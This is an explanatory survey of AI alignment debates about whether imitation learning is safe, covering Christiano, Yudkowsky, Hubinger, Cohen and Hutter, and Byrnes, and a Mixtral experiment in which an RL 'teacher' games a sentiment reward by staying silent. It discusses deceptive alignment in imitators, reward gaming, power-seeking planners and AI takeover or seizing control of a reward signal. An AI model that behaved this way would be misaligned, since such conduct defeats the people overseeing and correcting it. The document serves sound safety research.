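Later related work uses language models. In *LADDER* (2025), Simonds and Yoshiyama try to have these models improve themselves by recursively breaking problems down. In *RLSR* (2025), a model learns by RL from rewards it gives itself. Self-reward is closer to ALBA than to the 2018 experiment, and it again raises Christiano's worry about a model that helps to judge itself.

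### How exact does the copy have to be?

Amplification is safe only if the copies keep the person's good intentions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubted that they would. MIRI (2018) published his objections and Christiano's replies that May.

Yudkowsky thought exact imitation was the most interesting idea in the approach, because an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy. Reinforcement learning gives no such assurance. Suppose developers reward an AI for writing a program that solves a Rubik's cube. They can easily check that the program solves the cube, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. A person who didn't want to send the signals would not write that program, and neither would an exact copy of that person.

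He worried that this protection might disappear quickly once the copy was inexact. A copy that behaved exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points would probably still be safe. But if all we know is that people can't tell the copy from Christiano, we have no protection against anything people can't detect, including the hidden phone signals.

Imitating a person exactly is also harder than outperforming them. It is easier to build a Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shusaku than one whose play scholars can't tell from his. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI able to copy a person exactly would already have to be extremely powerful. Developers would need a way to trust that AI before they could use it to build a trustworthy one.

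His other main objection was that a system made of trustworthy parts is not always trustworthy. Christiano had described people who each work for one day and pass questions to one another, with nobody seeing the whole problem. If people who know only algebra carry out the steps of advanced engineering, they can't tell whether it serves a good or bad purpose, so their good intentions have no influence on it.

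Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible, but said his approach did not rely on it. He believed that harmful behaviour results from particular kinds of optimization, so an imperfect copy could make many mistakes without becoming hostile. To prevent harmful optimization, he wanted a more capable overseer, produced by amplification, to inspect the model's reasoning and recognise actions chosen for a harmful side effect. Developers would also look for situations where the model was especially likely to behave badly, or try to prove that it wouldn't. He considered both problems hard, and said that if either was impossible he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

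Christiano thought the disagreement about trustworthy parts was mainly about whether people can divide difficult thinking into pieces, and he hoped experiments on simple tasks would settle it. His replies made imitation much less central to the safety argument, because the copy no longer had to be good enough to guarantee safety as long as the overseer could catch its mistakes.

After OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, Christiano thought Yudkowsky's pessimism about imitation looked much worse than it had in 2018. In an online exchange with Nate Soares, also of MIRI, he said inexact imitations seemed likely to do useful work and share people's common-sense views of what one ought to do. He thought they would probably keep these qualities when many of them worked together, though he was less sure. He also found it quite plausible that all this would happen well before AI systems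 were powerful enough to imitate people only as a means to some other end.

Soares was not persuaded. He had little confidence that a stronger system would behave well just because a predecessor too weak to be dangerous had done so. He also doubted that a group of harmless reasoners could produce difficult insights without becoming dangerous as a group. He said he would be surprised if language models improved smoothly until they could program something as complex as Twitter by themselves. Language models have since become far better programmers, which supports Christiano's view. But developers now train them with RL as well as imitation, so their progress is weaker evidence about what imitation alone can do.

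### From imitation to approval

A harmless imitator can still be useless, like the robot that always knocks over its blocks. Christiano later explained that he had written *Against mimicry* mostly with amplified demonstrators in mind. Each round of amplification makes the demonstrator more capable, so it will eventually do things that the model being trained can't copy.

That was a major reason Christiano moved towards approval-based amplification, along with Ought, a non-profit research group whose board he sat on when Filan (2021) interviewed him. Here the model proposes an answer, an overseer (a person assisted by copies of the model) rates it, and the model is trained to get high ratings. A limited model can then earn a reward for the best answer it can manage, even if the overseer would have answered differently.

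The researcher Wei Dai summarised the reasons for the change after an email discussion with Christiano, Evan Hubinger and William Saunders. Saunders had added the practical reason that experiments with people were easier to run in the approval-based version. Dai suggested that the overseer could instead simplify its behaviour, as a teacher does for a child. It could make the demonstrations gradually harder, then back off and try another approach when the model stopped learning well. He received no reply on this point. Li and colleagues later found that small models learned more from short solutions, which gives the idea some support.

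Dai was also worried that a long enough RL run would eventually find and reinforce any answer that could trick the overseer into giving a high rating. Christiano suggested penalising the model for moving too far from an attempted imitation, or using the "meeting halfway" technique. He added that developers would have to fix such weaknesses anyway, because a competitive system needs to search for highly rated actions when people use it. Dai replied that the overseer could search more safely than the training process, because the overseer knows the particular situation and can decide how many options to try, whereas a training process follows rules its designers fixed in advance.

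### Hubinger's case for imitation

Hubinger, a researcher at MIRI, wanted to keep working on imitation because it is clear what perfect imitation would produce. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines Amp(M) as a person answering a question with access to a model M. Imitative amplification repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). If training succeeds perfectly, M answers as a person who could consult M would. The result is equivalent to an enormous tree of people who consult one another, which Christiano called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". People do all the thinking in the tree, so its designers can choose and instruct them.

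With approval-based training, the people in the tree alternate with models trained to give answers that people approve of. Hubinger considered that unsafe because human approval is easy to game. He didn't think it would help much to have people write their own answers first and then rate how close the model's answers were, because seeing the model's answers could change their judgement.

Saunders agreed that imitation was more likely to be safe for problems that people can solve without a search. But he suspected that many problems would require the people in the tree to search for the answer they would approve of most, which would bring back the same danger. *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights* expresses a related doubt, that the line between imitation and RL is blurrier than its author once thought.

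Dai pointed out that safety alone is easy to achieve, because the people in the tree could refuse to answer anything except arithmetic questions. Hubinger accepted this and clarified that he thought a carefully instructed tree was more likely to be uncompetitive than harmful. It might fail, for example, on problems that require a flash of insight and can't be solved by dividing them into smaller questions.

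Hubinger and Christiano were partly talking about different situations. Hubinger's argument is about a perfect imitator, which Hubinger notes would need infinite data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time. Christiano was concerned with a model that can't match its demonstrator.

Hubinger argued that the perfect case matters because better models come closer to it, and intensifying training is less likely to go wrong if that case is safe. This is a good reason to prefer imitation when the demonstrator stays the same. In amplification, however, the demonstrator improves along with the model, so the model may never match it.

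Christiano also worked on a proposal at OpenAI that uses imitation more narrowly. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* addresses the problem that a superhuman model may have learned things its trainers don't know, in which case human answers probably contain too little information to supervise it. The proposal relies on machine learning only for cases like those in the training data, and imitates how people generalise to new ones. The hope is that the model will answer as a person would if they had learned from all the same data. Its author described it as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

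## Would an AI that predicts people well be safe?

Yudkowsky disputed Christiano's claim that even a rough model of people would keep an imitator from killing them. He objected that a predictor might infer from people's sensible choices that a person takes whatever action maximizes expected utility, but get the person's values or way of reasoning slightly wrong. Its predictions would seem normal in familiar situations, but in an unfamiliar one it might predict that the person would kill the users, and the machine would then kill them.

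Christiano wasn't impressed, because this would be an objectively bad prediction, and comically bad to a human. He thought the dispute was about how hard it is to notice that such a prediction is bad, or at least uncertain, and whether noticing seems easy to us only because we are people predicting people. He still expected noticing to be fairly easy.

Another researcher, Ryan Carey, accepted this for a machine that samples from the actions people take, but not for one that optimizes. A search for the highest-scoring action can find the rare cases where the model of people is wrong.

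### Would a takeover be a bad imitation?

Cohen and Hutter defend pure imitation by arguing that an AI that took control and let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of any human. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. Training pushes the system to become indistinguishable from people, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain how training goes wrong.

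One reader objected that we have no data on what people would do with total power, and that some would surely choose to rule over everyone else. That is a fair criticism of the first half of the argument but not the second, because a tyrant would need to keep people alive to rule them. The argument is therefore more reassuring about extinction than about tyranny.

### A planner without human limits

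In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), AI researcher David Krueger described one way that training a model to imitate people might go wrong. He argued that because human decisions involve planning, a flexible model that favours simple explanations should learn to plan too, but probably not in exactly the human way. For example, a person might plan over a limited period, while the copy plans without any time limit. The copy could then have reasons to seek power that the person didn't have. Krueger was quite uncertain how much this mattered. He noted that the errors might be harmless, or that developers might use only kinds of model that can't plan.

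Cohen and Hutter reply that a learner has to explain all its data. The hypothesis that people act like people in most situations but optimally in a few would be cumbersome. No one has ever behaved like an unlimited planner, either. People may spend hours on the wording of a paper, but they don't take over the world to make sure it succeeds. An advanced learning algorithm will probably make any small change to its explanation that would fit the data better.

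This is a strong answer to the idea of a planner with no limits, because everyday life is full of evidence against it, such as people going home with work unfinished. The answer is weaker if the copy's limits differ from a person's only in new situations. Nobody in the training data had a realistic chance of taking over the world, so their failure to do it doesn't show whether they were unwilling or just unable. The imitator has to infer this from what people say and how they use smaller amounts of power. A good imitator would probably infer it correctly, but that assumes it is accurate about a situation no human has faced.

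### Hypotheses that contain manipulative agents

In 2016 Christiano raised the stranger possibility that intelligent beings in simulated universes could manipulate a very general predictor. He considers the argument only possibly correct for the advanced AI systems people will actually build. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction, the predictor treats every computer program as a possible explanation of its data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Some programs simulate whole universes, and some of those universes contain intelligent beings. These beings might guess that such predictors exist and deliberately broadcast data that match what one of them has seen, such as a record of human behaviour. Once the predictor gave this explanation enough weight, the beings could broadcast a well-timed mistake. The predictor would repeat it, perhaps helping to build an AI that served the beings' interests.

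Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings would have to choose which world to copy, presumably from a range of important and exploitable worlds. Under a rival explanation, the data come directly from a world in that range, with no beings involved. Both explanations must specify which world is ours and where in it the data come from, so the one with the beings has no advantage there. Cohen and Hutter consider the rival much simpler. Intelligence alone wouldn't lead the beings to attempt a resource-intensive scheme whose success they could never verify.

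In this kind of prediction, each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight. If the beings add 50 bits, their explanation gets less than a quadrillionth of the rival's weight. That protection would apply in new situations as well as familiar ones, because it doesn't require the beings to have already made a mistake. But it only works if the beings really do add length. A short description of a universe might produce inhabitants who work out for themselves which worlds are worth exploiting, while the rival has to define such worlds directly. Cohen and Hutter's claim that the rival is shorter is plausible, but it is based on judgement rather than measurement.

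### An imitator that only pretends

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described the possibility of deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training only because this helps it pursue some other goal later. In an imitator, an agent inside the network would work out what the person would do and output that, so that training left its own goals unchanged. The agent would pursue those goals once people were using the system. Because it would have imitated people perfectly throughout training, good training results would not be evidence against deceptive alignment.

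Cohen and Hutter point out that the original examples involve RL, although Hubinger believes the argument covers any kind of training. One of their two objections to the version about imitators is that the agent would need to believe that it runs on a machine on Earth, that training can alter it and that its outputs will later affect the world. None of these beliefs helps it predict people, so an agent that treated each prediction as its entire world would predict them just as well.

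The other objection is that during training, the agent only approves the output of the part of the network that imitates people. Cohen and Hutter point out that a rock could do that. Training would tend to repurpose the agent's parameters for something more useful, and the agent couldn't prevent this, because doing anything except approving would make the imitation worse.

Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument is not conclusive and that it depends on the network's design. For example, the agent and the imitating part might share parameters, though they expect the agent's unused abilities to fade even then. Also, a network whose agent always approves produces the same outputs as one without the agent, so training for accuracy alone does not favor removing it. Some other pressure has to remove it, such as a preference for simpler networks or competition for the parameters.

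### Does a predictor think like a person?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argued that language models face a harder task than being human. Suppose a web page lists the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the primes. Anyone can write such a list by choosing the primes first, but predicting it means factoring the product. The model also has to predict experimental results that a scientist reports only after seeing them. Predicting a person's mistakes also takes more understanding than making them. He concluded that it would be surprising if models solved this task by thinking as people do.

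In January 2023 he had also argued that a system able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept that it might contain this ability, but don't think this alone is dangerous. A planning routine takes a goal, a set of possible actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. The imitator would use this routine to predict what a person would do next, and would have no reason to carry out the plan itself.

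Christiano agreed that a language model is best thought of as a predictor, and that it would become much smarter than a human in the limit. But he thought the training task left open the important question of whether the model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a human would say, or *via* predicting it.

Christiano suggested a test in which a model predicts how a news story will turn out, then predicts what a person would write while thinking through the same question step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, the model gets some of its ability from copying useful human reasoning. If the first does better, the model is using information about news stories that the human reasoning leaves out. At the time, Christiano thought each method was better in some ways. He expected direct prediction to do better eventually, but also expected AI to transform the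 world well before then.

The difficulty of the task doesn't show which kind a model uses. Christiano compared it to rock-paper-scissors in which players see their opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a player can win a third of the games without making any progress toward breaking it. The researcher Jan Kulveit added that a predictor has limited resources, so the most efficient way to predict someone's systematic errors may often be to copy the process that produces them.

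This matters for safety because copied human reasoning is easier for people to follow and more likely to come with human limits and common sense. But the test is now harder to interpret, because developers use RL to improve the reasoning that models write. One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* said that by 2024, the question of what a model trained only to predict human text could do no longer mattered in practice.

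### What RL does to a predictive model

Developers usually begin with a base policy, a model trained to predict text, and then use RL to raise its score on some measure. To keep the new policy from drifting too far, they often subtract a penalty based on KL divergence. The policy π is trained to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ base policy),

where β sets the size of the penalty. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that this objective is used both with human ratings and with automatic checks of correctness, though practical algorithms only approximate it.

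The best possible policy under this objective, derived in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), multiplies the base policy's probability for each output by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a harmful output has a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy and earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0, its probability rises to about 2% with β = 0.1 and to 99.8% with β = 0.05. An output is certain to be excluded only if its probability under the base policy is exactly zero.

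Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025) that a base policy trained by prediction can't be relied on to rule out what people would never do. Good prediction makes the divergence from demonstrator to model small, but safety requires a small divergence from the RL agent to the demonstrator. If the demonstrator never presses a certain button and the model presses it 0.1% of the time, the divergence from demonstrator to model is 0.001 nats. For an agent that behaves exactly like the model, the divergence from agent to model is zero, but the divergence from agent to demonstrator is infinite.

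Their main theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter programs. For each explanation, there is a twin that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, and then predicts whatever actions will earn nearly the maximum reward. The extra length of the twin's program, in bits, is at most

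Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d.

Here K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the reward function and E is the event. The third term covers a number used in the search, which is v, the reward level to beat, multiplied by ξ, the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for the search.

The twin therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of the original explanation's weight. Both make identical predictions until the event happens, so earlier data can't change that ratio. After the event, an RL agent can behave as the twin predicts for the rest of its lifetime with a total penalty of about Δ bits, or about 35 nats if Δ were 50. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this raises the penalty extraordinarily slowly.

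The twin resembles the planner that Krueger worried about. A pure imitator gives it little weight and will rarely act on it, but an RL agent favors it because it earns more reward. This is Carey's distinction between sampling and optimizing, and it explains how Cohen and Hutter can consider imitation probably safe while warning about RL on top of it. The danger also depends on the reward. The theorem shows that the agent can get nearly the maximum reward while staying close to the imitator. We have to assume separately that doing so would be harmful, for instance because the agent would seize control of its reward signal.

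### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder version of this effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The base model played a student in a conversation, and an RL agent built from the same model played the teacher. The agent earned more reward when a separate program scored the student's replies as more positive. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the researchers capped the agent's total divergence from the base model at 10 or 20 nats.

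With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which reliably scored 0.5 out of 1. The teacher used much of its budget at the start to establish this pattern, and staying silent after that used very little. With 10 nats, the teacher also moved toward silence but couldn't maintain it as consistently.

A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the base model does in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations included a teacher who kept answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The base model apparently made this simple behaviour more likely than it is among people.

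GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the base model to the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time, and to the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time. Making conversations longer without raising the budget didn't make silence less common, and with 20 nats silence became more common. The researchers therefore advise developers to track the total divergence over a conversation, not just the average per token.

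The result supports part of the theory by showing that an agent can easily steer an imitative model into simple behaviour that is rare in people. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that high-reward behaviour is simple in general. The behaviour observed, a teacher staying silent, is also far less serious than a catastrophe.

### An imitator that asks for help

They propose to fix this by replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I *mightn't* do". The imitator ranks its explanations of the demonstrator by weight and keeps as credible each one that has at least a fixed fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the credible explanations assigns, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

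Suppose two explanations of a driver's behavior remain credible. One gives braking a 90% chance and swerving 10%, while the other gives them 70% and 30%. The imitator brakes with probability 70%, swerves with probability 10% and asks for help the remaining 20% of the time. If either explanation gives swerving a 0% chance, the imitator won't swerve.

If α is small enough, the true explanation stays in the set with high probability. When it does, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so an RL agent that stays within a given divergence of the imitator is at least as close to the demonstrator.

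Requests for help become rarer but may never stop. The sum over time of the cube of their probability is finite, but a probability that falls as t^(−0.4) meets this condition and still produces about 6,600 requests in the first million steps.

Nobody knows how to build this imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of models might approximate the set of explanations, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might leave out an important explanation. The guarantee also assumes that the candidates included the true explanation from the start, and this assumption failed for the block-stacking robot. An agent that avoids everything a person might not do will also miss some good ideas that no person would try. The researchers expect performance somewhat beyond human level, but not the best that AI could achieve.

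### Can an imitator keep learning?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks pure imitation has a more basic limit. In 2025 he debated this with Cole Wyeth, who had proposed an alignment plan that relied on imitation being safe. Byrnes argued that imitation can capture what a person knows at a given time, but not how that person learns over months and years. Developers could add a separate method for continual learning, but then the system would no longer be a pure imitator and Cohen and Hutter's argument wouldn't cover it. He gave the example of a Pac-Man agent that copies players who are kind to the ghosts, but will soon stop being kind if it then learns from the game's score.

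Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, explains the limit in more detail. Suppose a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learns to imitate another program as that program gets better at an Atari game over a million steps. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights. To keep imitating the program, the transformer would have to reproduce the effects of millions of further changes to the program's weights without changing its own. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out those effects is to run the learning algorithm itself.

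Some readers replied that a language model can write notes to itself and build on them. Byrnes answered that a frozen model has to reinterpret its notes each time it produces a token. He predicted that a model trained on no linear algebra couldn't extend the subject just by reading textbooks about it, although nobody had run that experiment. Another reader countered that RL might teach models to write notes they could build on. If so, the model might keep learning, but its training would again have gone beyond imitation.

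Wyeth answered that imitation could include learning itself. He wanted a system trained only to imitate people, but over much longer periods, so that it would learn new things as they do. It would need a good continual learning algorithm to start from, but its objective would still be to match a human. He agreed that if a frozen transformer had watched the game-playing program AlphaZero reach grandmaster strength at chess, it couldn't continue to a far superhuman level by itself. He thought a future imitator could, if it was able to practise as much as AlphaZero did.

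They didn't resolve the disagreement. Byrnes also asked why, if such an imitator were possible, Wyeth wouldn't run a million fast copies of one trusted person to work on AI safety. Wyeth replied that it might be hard to imitate someone faithfully for 1,000 years, and that since nobody has lived that long, it isn't clear what a faithful imitation would do.
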